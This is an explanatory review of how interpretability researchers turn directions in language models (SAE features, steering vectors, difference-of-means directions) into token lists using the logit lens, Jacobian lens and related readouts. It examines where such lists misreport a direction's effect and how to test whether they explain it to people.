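# Do lists of tokens explain a language model's internal directions to people, and how can that be tested?

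## How a direction in a language model becomes a list of tokens

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. To make each prediction, it computes with long strings of unlabelled numbers. Researchers who try to label these numbers work in mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

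A token list is one of the easiest labels to produce for a direction inside a language model. A researcher takes a direction that seems to stand for some concept, scores every token in the model's vocabulary against it, and lists the ten or twenty that score highest. A reader who sees "hair, Hair, hairs" will naturally conclude that the direction has to do with hair. Whether such a list explains the direction depends partly on the reader and partly on how the list was made.

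### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. Many tokens are whole words, and others are fragments of words. The model looks up a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, for each token and then passes it through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers (*interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist).

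Each layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block transforms the vector at its own position. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

next vector = current vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is its value at a given layer and position as the model processes a given text. At the first layer the activation holds little more than the identity of the current token, but by the last layer it holds the information the model uses to predict the next one.

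The unembedding matrix, W_U, turns that final vector into a prediction. It has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and each row is a vector with the same number of entries as the residual stream. Multiplying by W_U means taking the inner product of the final vector with each row, which is done by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Each inner product is a token's score, or logit, and a token gets a high score if its row points in much the same direction as the final vector.

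### Directions, SAE features and steering vectors

Any vector with the same number of coordinates as the activations defines a direction in activation space, but interpretability researchers usually use the word for a vector that they take to represent a property or concept. Activations should lie further along that vector when the property or concept is present. The space can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has coordinates, and models appear to use this to store more concepts than they have coordinates. This is called superposition, and it is why a single coordinate seldom has a clear meaning and researchers have to search for directions.

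The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed a direction for the helpful-assistant persona in Qwen3-32B. They took the difference between the model's average activation over answers it gave without special instructions and its average over answers it gave while playing a character. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) computed directions for single concepts. They recorded the activation just before a model responded to "Tell me about" a concept, then subtracted the average over 100 other concepts to remove what the prompts had in common.

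A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. It is a separate network that converts an activation x into a much longer vector a, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from it:

a = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec

The W's and b's are learned numbers, and σ is a function that keeps the entries of a from going negative. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries of a at once. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a is typically 16 to 128 times as long as x. Each row of W_dec is an SAE feature, a direction in the original space that the autoencoder adds to the reconstruction in proportion to the matching entry of a.

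A steering vector is a direction v that a researcher adds to a model's activations h while the model is running, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steered by turning up single SAE features, including one whose top tokens were all forms of "hair". At a suitable strength, the model continued the words "She saw" with a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, it repeated the word "hair" over and over.

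### Reading a direction and reading an activation

A token-level readout is any method that scores every token in the vocabulary against a vector. The vector can be an activation or a fixed direction. The arithmetic is the same for both, but the resulting lists mean different things.

An activation comes from one position in one text. For example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top token in their readout was "orange". Anyone can compare that list with the instruction and the sentence and judge whether it makes sense.

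The token list for a fixed direction shows which tokens' scores would rise most if someone added the direction to an activation. Ignoring normalisation, a token's score for h + αv is its score for h plus α times its score for v, where h is the activation and v is the direction. A token at the top of the list for v may therefore still rank far from the top in any text the model processes. A fixed direction also doesn't come from a particular text, so there is no surrounding sentence to check the list against. The most striking demonstrations of readouts tend to use activations, and a further argument is needed to show that readouts also work for directions.

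### The logit lens

The oldest of the common readouts is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes a vector h from the middle of the model and treats it as though it had already reached the end:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The function norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its final step. As defined in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Multiplying by W_U then gives one score per token. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving positive numbers that sum to one, like probabilities.

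Only the order of the scores matters for a token list. Softmax doesn't change that order, and neither does dividing the whole vector by one positive number, but the learned gain can, because it scales some coordinates more than others. To turn a direction v into a token list, one replaces h with v.

The logit lens often produced sensible intermediate predictions from GPT-2. After "GPT-3, an", for example, some layers ranked "enormous" or "massive" highly. This was not guaranteed, because a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer, and the logit lens would then produce nonsense. Nostalgebraist's explanation for why this doesn't happen is that each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning unless something in training causes them to change. A common penalty on large weights also favours spreading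 a computation over many small steps.

However, the logit lens approximates all the remaining layers by the identity, the map that leaves a vector unchanged (*U-Space*, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues consider this approximation reasonable late in the model but increasingly poor towards the beginning.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces that assumption with a measurement. Suppose we slightly nudge the activation at layer ℓ and position t while the model processes a prompt. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at position t and, through attention, at later positions t′. For a small enough nudge, the shift is proportional to it. The Jacobian, ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, is the matrix of these proportions. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final vector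 per unit of change in the j-th number of the earlier one.

The next step is to average these matrices:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and prompts

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled to resemble the text on which models first train. The outcome is one square matrix per layer, which they compute once for a given model and then reuse. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5 they stopped at the second-to-last layer, since including the last one sometimes added noise to the lists.) The readout first applies this matrix and then proceeds as before:

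J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ is the identity, the J-lens reduces to the logit lens. One can also apply J_ℓ to the token rows of W_U instead of to the activation h. The rows of the resulting matrix, W_U J_ℓ, are the J-lens vectors, one for each token. Up to normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with h.

The method averages over many prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to produce a word with that prompt's particular use of the concept. Suppose a direction stands for rivers. A nudge along it might raise "fleuve" in a request for a French translation, "Nile" in a geography quiz, and "banks" in a news story about a flood. Averaging over a thousand prompts shrinks the effects peculiar to any one of them, leaving what should be the effect they share, presumably on "river". Gurnee and colleagues describe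 the result as what an activation disposes the model to say, on average across contexts, should the occasion arise.

One of their experiments fits this description rather well. They told a model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, while adding the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the user's side of the conversation. The word appeared in the model's reply only when it had to name the thought. But the method had constructed that vector for a single token, and an arbitrary direction with "lightning" at the top of its list might behave differently.

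Averaging also loses information. If a direction raises a token's score in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average is zero and the token is missing from the list, even though the direction affects it in every context. The average also combines present and future positions, so the list can mix words the model is about to produce with words that name the general topic. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), which treats the J-lens mathematically as an expectation over anticipated outputs, makes a similar distinction between short-range token predictions and predictions of key concepts. Gurnee and colleagues tried counting only the current position, counting only later ones, and holding attention fixed, and report that their qualitative results held.

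### An example in two dimensions

The two lenses can give different lists of tokens for the same direction, even in a model with only three tokens and two numbers per vector. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and J is the map that swaps the two coordinates, turning (1, 0) into (0, 1). This example ignores normalisation.

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit lens score | J-lens score |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
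| loan | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 |
| the | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For "river", the logit lens computes 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, and the J-lens computes 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Softmax turns the logit lens scores into about 83% for "river", 12% for "the" and 4% for "loan". The J-lens gives "loan" 66% and "river" 24%. Both lists come from the same direction, but someone who saw only the first would probably call it a river direction, while someone who saw only the second would think of banks and money.

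A swap of coordinates is an extreme case, but the two lenses can also differ greatly in real models. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses' vectors for the same token by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the average similarity was near zero. It rose to about 0.7 a little past the middle and approached 1 in the last few layers, where the choice of lens hardly matters.

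### Other ways to get a list

A third lens, the tuned lens, also applies a map at each layer before unembedding, but its makers train the map to match the model's final prediction. This training makes the lens good at predicting the output, but Gurnee and colleagues found that it also tends to make the lens miss the intermediate concepts they hoped to see.

Another method lists the tokens whose input embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the direction. These embeddings are the rows of the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors at the start and also has one row per token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so this method is close to the logit lens, except that cosine similarity ignores the length of a row. If the rows in the example are used for both input and output, "the" has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction and "river" has 0.89, although the inner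 product for "the" was only a twentieth as large. In a model with separate matrices, the nearest embeddings reflect tokens as inputs. They are a weak basis for labelling a direction from the middle of a model, since nostalgebraist found that GPT-2's vectors stop resembling their input tokens almost immediately after the first layer.

An SAE feature's decoder vector already lies in the space of activations, so researchers multiply it directly by the unembedding matrix W_U and sort the tokens by score. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a feature whose highest-scoring tokens are "Food" and "food", which researchers would usually label a food feature. Researchers often use this projection as a quick check on features they have selected by other means. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) selected features that respond differently to, for example, positive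 and negative film reviews, and then used W_U to confirm that the features were semantically coherent.

Finally, sparse decomposition produces a list by searching for a small set of J-lens vectors that, added together with non-negative weights, come as close as possible to the direction. The list is usually less repetitive than one made by ranking tokens individually, because near-synonyms have similar vectors, so once one is in the set the others contribute little. But the reconstruction is rough. For the "Tell me about" directions, sixteen J-lens vectors accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the variance, though in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments that part had far more influence than the rest on which concept the model named.

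### Choices behind every list

After choosing a readout, researchers must still decide how many tokens to show. Nostalgebraist called the single top guess a reductive window on the full set of scores. Arad and colleagues use the top 20, which for a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's would be about one token in 2,500. No number is correct in itself, because a short list can miss a second theme and a long one includes tokens with very low scores.

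Raw lists are also repetitive, because the vocabulary holds many versions of the same word. The five highest tokens for one feature in Arad and colleagues' paper are all spellings of "primary" that differ only in capitals and in whether a space comes first, so the reader learns only one word. Merging the variants frees four places, and it also makes sense to drop punctuation and very frequent words. But filtering can make a list misleading. In the two-dimensional example, the top two tokens under the logit lens are "river" and "the". If "the" is removed as uninformative, "loan" moves up to second place with a score of −1. The list then presents "loan" as part of the direction's meaning, even though the direction pushes that word down.

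The sign of a score also matters. Entries of a in a sparse autoencoder cannot be negative, so it is natural to read the highest-scoring tokens. A difference of two averages can be read in both directions, and the lowest-scoring tokens may be half of what there is to explain. For their assistant direction, Yoo and colleagues reported that the highest-scoring tokens were nouns to do with assistance, while Chinese literary terms dominated the lowest. The literary terms make some sense for a direction that runs from role-playing to plain assistance, but nobody could have guessed them from the top of the list. They also ran a sparse decomposition, and in 26 of their 31 languages the first token it selected was "recommendations" or "policies", though "policies" would not make many readers think of a helpful assistant.

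The list of tokens can also depend on the layer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the model, readable concepts from roughly 38% to 92% of the depth, and little besides the next token after that. In the citrus example, words such as "fruit" and "imagine" appeared at intermediate layers, and by the final layers the top token was "edly", the rest of "crookedly". For a fixed direction, the logit lens gives the same list at every layer because its formula doesn't include the layer. The J-lens can give different lists because it uses a different matrix for each layer.

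## Where token lists misreport what a direction does

Every readout ranks the whole vocabulary, so it returns a list of top-scoring tokens for any vector, even one made of random numbers. Readers know to ignore a list of obvious junk, but a sensible-looking list can mislead them because it may describe something other than what the direction does.

### Early layers

Meaningless token lists are most common in a model's early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that even the J-lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A researcher who gets a meaningless list there can't tell whether the direction itself is meaningless or the readout doesn't work at that depth.

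In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured this problem for the logit lens in models that process images as well as text. They used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the top five tokens for each image patch's vector was related to the image. In the lower layers of the nine models they trained, fewer than 25% of patches had a related token. In the models built on OLMo-7B, an open language model, this rose to between 60% and 80% by layers 24 and 30.

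But early layers are sometimes readable. Arad and colleagues applied the logit lens to SAE features from Gemma-2, a family of Google models, and found many coherent lists as early as layers 0 and 1. This is probably because Gemma-2, like GPT-2, uses the same matrix for input and output. An early feature that detects a particular token will resemble that token's row in the matrix, so the logit lens puts the token at the top of the list. The list then correctly shows what activates the feature, but it may have little to do with the feature's effect on the output.

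### Concepts without a token of their own

A readout can only name things that have their own token. Krojer and colleagues give the example of "belfry", which the vocabulary splits into "b", "elf" and "ry". No row of the unembedding matrix stands for a belfry, so at best the list contains a related word such as "tower", or an unrecognisable fragment. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, makes the same point about numbers. Many models split numbers into single digits, so a model that reaches 22 halfway through a calculation has no token for that number, although the reviewer thinks it probably has a direction for it.

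The review also describes a case where one vocabulary happens to have a token that others lack. The reviewer, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model whose vocabulary has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases. On ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and lines of poetry that could pass for prose, the readouts often contained tokens meaning "what does this mean" or "this sentence". When the team steered against these tokens' J-lens vectors, the model became worse at identifying what kind of text it was processing. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally explained the pun, but with the steering it responded that the egg was a good, nutritious breakfast.

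The reviewer suspects that models trained mainly on English have similar directions, but a token list could not show them because no single English token means "what does this mean". These results are preliminary because the team chose the prompts by hand, used only two for each kind of text, and found that removing the directions, rather than steering against them, had little effect.

### What activates a direction and what it promotes

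A list such as "hair, Hair, hairs" could mean that the direction becomes active when the text mentions hair, or that turning the direction up makes the model write about hair. Arad and colleagues measured these two properties separately for SAE features and found that features rarely have both.

For the input score, they collected between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate a feature and noted the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of these tokens that also appear in the feature's top 20 under the logit lens. For the output score, they turned the feature up strongly while the model processed the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They then found whichever of the 20 listed tokens ranked highest among the model's predictions and computed

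P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

where r is the token's rank, |V| is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the feature turned up minus P without it. The vocabulary is so large that the factor in brackets is almost 1 for any highly ranked token, which makes the score roughly the probability of the best token on the list. A high score is therefore evidence for one of the 20 tokens and leaves the other 19 untested.

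They scored 100 random features from every layer, 2,600 in the smaller version of Gemma-2 and 4,200 in the larger one. In the first half of the model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round. Some of their examples from the smaller model show how little one can tell from the list itself:

| Top token | Layer | Input score | Output score | What the model wrote under steering |
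|---|---|---|---|---|
| primary | 8 | 0.82 | 0.000005 | "school", over and over |
| hair | 22 | 0 | 0.81 | a sentence about a girl's messy hair |
| contact | 18 | 0.87 | 0.22 | "the lenses of the lenses" |

The lists for the "primary" and "hair" features both begin with five spellings of one word, but the "primary" list describes what activates the feature, while the "hair" list describes the feature's effect on the output. Strongly steering with the "primary" feature produces "school", as if the model had just read "primary". The "hair" feature has an input score of zero, which means that none of the tokens that most activated it were on its list. Steering with the "contact" feature promotes "lenses", a word that often follows "contact". "Lenses" is on that feature's list, but so far down that a shorter list would have left it out.

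Images of text produce the same confusion. For a patch showing the word "couch", Krojer and colleagues found that the logit lens gave "potato", which is a reasonable guess at the next word but describes the patch poorly.

Mismatches of this kind are common. About 60% of the features that Arad and colleagues sampled had output scores below 0.01, meaning roughly that no token on the list reached a probability of 1% even under strong steering. In continuations of up to 20 tokens, the model produced an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens when steered with all the features, and 1.1 to 1.4 when steered with only those that scored above 0.9.

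That improvement is partly a result of how it was measured, since the output score and the count of listed tokens both depend on the same list. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent check. It uses a language model to grade the steered text for the intended concept, fluency and relevance to the instructions. Dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average grade from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of the larger model, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31.

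In the middle layers, both scores were low. Arad and colleagues suggest that these features play intermediate roles, neither closely tied to the input nor strongly promoting any output. But they compute both scores from each feature's logit lens list, which they assume describes the feature accurately. If the list is wrong, both scores will be low even for a feature with a clear trigger and a strong effect.

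Descriptions based only on the text that activates a feature have the opposite weakness, since they leave out the feature's effect on the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) suggest using both kinds of evidence, according to Arad and colleagues. For a token list, this would mean showing the reader some activating text alongside the list.

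### Frequent tokens

Some tokens appear on many lists for reasons unrelated to the direction. In GPT-2, the final normalisation adds the same learned vector b to every vector it processes, so each token's score includes its entry in W_U b, whatever the direction. These constants would produce a list even for a vector of zeros.

A hobbyist who tried to reproduce the J-lens on GPT-2 found a correlation of 0.656 between the constants and the logarithm of each token's frequency in ordinary text, so common tokens such as commas and spaces start with an advantage. A variant that kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each J-lens matrix seemed to beat the logit lens at recovering the model's next token in 7 of 11 layers. However, only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 prompts, and all were generic filler.

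The unmodified J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the next token in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is weak evidence about larger models, because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 and recovering the next token isn't the J-lens's main purpose. However, the J-lens was also worse at predicting the five tokens after that, which is harder to explain by these two facts.

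Many newer models have no such vector b, but the lengths of the rows in W_U can cause a similar problem. For a random direction, the typical size of a token's score is proportional to the length of its row. Suppose one token's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and another token's row is twice as long, so its scores have a standard deviation of 2. If the scores are normally distributed, the second token is about 700 times as likely to score above 4. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* raises this as a possible reason why English words are so common in J-lens readouts, even when the model is processing another language. If English tokens have slightly longer rows, they will appear disproportionately often among the top tokens.

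Subtracting W_U b removes the constant, and dividing each score by the length of the token's row corrects for length. But a row's length may also reflect how the model uses the token, so dividing by it could remove information as well as bias.

### Directions that work without a readable list

A direction can have a large and useful effect even when its token list looks like nonsense. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors to imitate the results of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. They left the original model unchanged and added one trained vector at each of several layers. On most tasks, this recovered over 85% of the improvement from full training.

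They also trained vectors at single layers and read them with a version of the logit lens. The vectors with readable token lists worked less well than the ones without. From layer 2 to layer 20, the top tokens were mostly unrelated word fragments and symbols. From about layer 26, the lists increasingly included "Wait", "But", "perhaps" and "Alternatively", which are words one would expect from a model that has learned to check its reasoning.

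Cai and colleagues suggest that later layers can give a vector added early in the model different effects in different contexts. A vector added near the output passes through fewer layers, so it promotes "Wait" at every position, even when there is nothing to reconsider. As support, they found that late vectors worked better when their strength could vary from token to token.

If this explanation is right, no single list could fully describe an early vector. The J-lens would average away effects that vary by context, though it might still reveal something that the simpler readout did not show.

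Another of their experiments raises doubts about explaining a behaviour through a single direction. They trained a series of steering vectors for a small reasoning model, each perpendicular to the earlier ones at the same layer. On a science test, the model's accuracy was 67.5% with the first vector and 62.0% with the eighth. Perpendicular directions need not share any top tokens, so researchers could get quite different lists for directions that have nearly the same effect.

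### Comparing with random directions

To judge whether a readout has any structure, one needs to know what a direction with no meaning would produce. Cai and colleagues measured how evenly a readout spreads probability over the vocabulary, using normalised entropy:

H = −(1/log V) × Σ p log p

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and the sum is over the probability p of each token. H is 1 if every token is equally likely and 0 if one token has all the probability. They drew random vectors from a normal distribution, put them through the same readout, and got an average H of 0.9498. For a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, that is as spread out as a distribution with equal probability on about 82,000 tokens and none on the rest.

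Steering vectors from early and middle layers had entropies close to the random-vector baseline, and those from about layer 26 onwards fell below it. The unembedding matrix gives random vectors an entropy of about 0.95, so a similar value for a steering vector is not evidence of a concept. The late vectors' readouts are more concentrated than chance would produce, so the unembedding matrix alone does not explain them.

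But entropy doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so H would be the same if someone swapped "Wait" and "perhaps" for random strings. A low value can't show that the top tokens belong together or that they describe the direction. A value near the baseline doesn't show that a direction is meaningless either, since the early steering vectors worked well despite their random-looking readouts.

Random vectors may also be too easy a comparison. They are equally likely to point in any direction, whereas a model's activations vary far more along some directions than others. Cai and colleagues found that only 1 to 2% of their steering vectors' squared length lay in the tenth of dimensions where activations vary most, compared with an expected 10% for random vectors. A difference between two average activations could easily have more than 10% of its squared length in those dimensions.

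A stricter baseline would build meaningless directions the same way as the real ones. If the real direction comes from subtracting one group of texts' average from another's, one could shuffle the texts between the groups before subtracting. If the shuffled direction also gives a tidy list, for example about cooking, the tidiness probably comes from the texts or the model rather than the concept.

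### The Jacobian lens as a correction

The J-lens is the most direct attempt to fix the weaknesses of the logit lens. But *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that much of the J-lens's measured advantage comes from counting later positions rather than from correcting for the layers in between. In the original comparisons, versions of the J-lens that counted only the current position were just mildly better than the logit lens.

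The review's example is the name "Michael Jordan". By the time the model has processed "Jordan", it has already retrieved "basketball", though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. Counting later positions therefore makes "basketball" easier to detect. When Gurnee and colleagues inspected the readouts themselves, they still judged the current-position version better than the logit lens in earlier layers.

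The reviewer's team tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts of 128 tokens, instead of the original 1,000 prompts. The original paper's tests suggest that even ten are nearly enough. The reviewer considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results are mixed. The tests on multilingual text and on typos worked. Swapping concepts to change what the model reported had a weak effect in the right direction. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because the team made a mistake or because Qwen is a weaker model.

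One test used questions that need an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country that makes champagne. Replacing the final answer, Paris, in the model's activations always worked better than replacing the intermediate step, France. The directions for France and Paris may overlap, so it is hard to tell whether the J-lens had found a separate intermediate step. The reviewer expects the J-lens to produce many false positives and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

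For a fixed direction, the J-lens can make a list from the middle layers more accurate, but it can't add "belfry" to the vocabulary or show what activates the direction.

### Words in context instead of tokens

LatentLens interprets vectors by comparing them with stored activations instead of using the unembedding matrix. Krojer and colleagues ran about three million short image descriptions through a language model and stored its activations for individual tokens at eight layers. To interpret the vector for an image patch, they find the stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to it and list the words those activations came from, with the surrounding phrases. One patch showing a church tower matched "clocks" in the phrase "large tower with clocks". Because the method keeps the whole phrase, it can also join the tokens "b", "elf" and "ry" back into "belfry".

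GPT-5 judged each patch from five candidate words and the image with the patch marked. A patch counted as interpretable if at least one word related to it or to the rest of the image. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of patches were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the nearest input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens. LatentLens mostly scored between 60% and 85% in the nine models the team trained, even in the early layers, but only 33 to 35% in two larger models from other developers.

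Krojer and colleagues checked the GPT-5 judge against their own judgements on 1,020 sets of candidate words from the three methods, with an average of 1.8 people looking at each. The judge agreed with the human majority in 84.4% of cases. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68. Its formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 51% of cases. The people doing the rating were the developers of LatentLens, and they could probably often recognise a logit lens list by its word fragments. They could also see the image. Their task was to decide whether the words fitted a visible patch, which is much easier than working out what a vector represents from the words alone.

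The standard for success was also fairly lenient. In one experiment, the team trained a model only to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image. The share of interpretable patches fell from 72%, but about 38% still counted as interpretable because of the same few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Words like these fit almost any picture, so a judge can accept them even when they don't distinguish one vector from another.

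LatentLens might also work for fixed directions in a text model, but this would be a different test. A difference between two averages may not resemble the model's activation for any word in any sentence, and then even the closest matches would be poor. The matches would also be words whose activations resemble the direction, which aren't necessarily the words it promotes. Krojer and colleagues say they haven't studied whether what LatentLens finds in a vector affects the model's later behaviour.

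## What it means for a token list to explain a direction to a person

Someone who gets a token list for a fixed direction has nothing to check it against, whereas the judges of LatentLens could see the picture. We need to decide what a person should be able to do with the list before we can test whether it has explained the direction to them.

The least demanding standard is coherence, which means that the words in the list seem to belong together. Researchers can test this by asking people to rate the lists, along with some lists of unrelated words to identify raters who call everything coherent. Another standard is agreement, which means that people who see only the list give it similar names. Testing this requires several people working separately and a rule for when two names count as the same.

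Identification means that people can match the list to the right concept among several options. To test this, someone has to know the right concept beforehand. The result also depends heavily on the wrong options, since "hair" is easier to pick out next to "geology" than next to "beards". Prediction means that the list helps people tell in advance when the direction will be active or what it will do. Researchers have to run the model to check those predictions.

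### Passing one test and failing another

Psychologists have used groups of three words to test separately whether people can tell that the words are related and whether they can name the link. *Goat*, *pass* and *green* all go with "mountain", whereas *spoon*, *lion* and *ticket* have no common link (both examples come from *Personality, Stress, and Intuition*). According to *Intuition and Insight*, people can correctly sort such groups into coherent and incoherent ones even when they can't name the linking word. A high coherence rating therefore doesn't show that the rater knows what the words have in common.

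*Intuitive Judgments in Depression and the Role of Processing Fluency* reviews evidence that the feeling of coherence also depends partly on how easily people process the words and on a slight positive emotion. A list of five spellings of "primary" is very easy to read, so raters may find it coherent for reasons that have little to do with the direction.

The four claims also don't each depend on the one before. A list can fail on agreement and still pass on identification, because someone who can't come up with "mountain" unaided would probably pick it at once from a choice of "mountain", "kitchen" and "violin".

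A token list can also be easy to label without showing which sense of a word the direction represents. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the row for "insect" from the row for "bug" in a small Qwen model's unembedding matrix, then finds the rows closest to the resulting direction. Apart from the two original tokens, the seven closest were all forms of "bug", such as "Bug", "bugs" and "BUG". Almost anyone would call this a bug direction. But someone who saw only these seven tokens would have to guess between insects and software faults, because words such as "debug" and "glitch" came further down the list, with roughly half the alignment of the top row.

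A reader may correctly identify what a direction represents from its token list and still wrongly predict what activates it or what steering with it does. Readers would easily match Arad and colleagues' "primary" list to the word "primary", but they would hardly expect steering with that feature to make the model repeat "school". *DECODE* (2026), which examines how experts check automatically generated descriptions of features, describes a feature that responded to "station", "static", "Stanford" and apparently every other word beginning with "sta" except "state", which had its own feature. The expert, who was working from activating text, noticed the gap only when comparing the two features. A reader who saw only the three words would expect the first feature to respond to "state" as well.

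Someone who correctly predicts which words steering will make more common may also be wrong about whether the response will express the intended concept. *From Stories to Features* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards various concepts and, for each one, counted how often 20 words typical of stories about it appeared. These words came from the stories, not from a readout of the direction. As the steering strength rose from 0.1 to 0.5, their share of the output grew from 2.26% to 3.99%, while the average score for successful steering rose only from 1.19 to 1.35. Across 20 pairs of opposed concepts, the correlation between the increase in these words and the steering score was 0.36.

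### "Happy" and "guilty"

The bug example comes from work on a more general problem. A token has one row in the unembedding matrix, however many meanings it has, so its score alone can't show which meaning the model is using. The Sparse Readout Prism tries to separate the meanings by training a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the matrix, where an ordinary SAE would use activations. It rewrites the row for token v as

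w_v = μ + Σ z_v,i d_i + r_v

Here μ is the average row, each d_i is a learned direction, z_v,i is the amount of that direction in the row, and r_v is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If h is the vector that the lens passes to the unembedding matrix, the token's score splits up in the same way:

score of v = h·μ + Σ z_v,i (h·d_i) + h·r_v

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution. The team labeled each feature by looking at the tokens whose rows use it most, so every feature has a token list.

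One of their prompts ends "After reviewing the evidence, the jury found the defendant". A feature with "guilty" and "guilt" among its top tokens raised the score for "guilty", but a feature with the top tokens "happy" and "happily" also raised it slightly. The second list is coherent, and readers would presumably agree on a name for it and pick "happiness" from a set of alternatives. But they would not predict that the feature raises the score for "guilty" in this prompt. He and colleagues concluded that the tokens give little evidence for the legal sense of "guilty".

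In the formula, the amounts z can't be negative, so a feature can raise a token's score only if that token's row contains some of it. "Guilty" can also describe a feeling, so perhaps the feature covers adjectives for feelings in general, with "happy" at the top of the list because its row contains the most of the feature. In that case the list is too short rather than wrong, and "guilty" is below the cut-off. He and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Small contributions are also normal here. In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, it took a median of 76 features to account for 80% of the total size of the contributions to a score.

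### How the labels were audited

A language model drafted the feature labels, and one of the paper's authors then checked whether each label described the top tokens and whether the feature's contribution supported the interpretation given in the figure. The author judged 85 of the 99 labels readable and the other 14 to be about a token's form, such as capital letters or a leading space. Only 66 labels passed both checks, so at least 19 readable labels, more than a fifth, did not support the figure's interpretation, including the label for the "happy" feature.

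The team also ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times as a blinded judge. Each run was given only the top 20 tokens for each feature, without the author's label, the contribution or the claim in the figure. All three runs gave the same rating for 93.4% of the 91 distinct features. Some features appeared more than once, for 99 appearances in total. The majority rating was coherent for 76 of these, mixed for 4 and token form for 19. It matched the author's rating for 81.8% of appearances. Where the two differed, usually the model had rated the feature coherent and the author had not.

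The blinded runs are evidence only about coherence, because the judge couldn't see the contribution and so couldn't assess whether it made sense. Three runs of one model with the same prompt are also much less independent than judgments from three people. A single author who knew what each figure should show did the second check, which caught the "happy" feature. No outside reader named a feature or predicted its effect.

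He and colleagues have better evidence that the features carry information about meaning. For 20 ambiguous words, they picked the eight features whose contributions best separated each sense in training examples, then used them to classify new sentences. Balanced accuracy, which gives each sense equal weight, was 89.9%, compared with 40.8% when they shuffled the training labels. The classifier used only feature numbers and contributions, so it would have done equally well if every token list had been unreadable. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the lists help a person.

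### Why none of this establishes faithfulness

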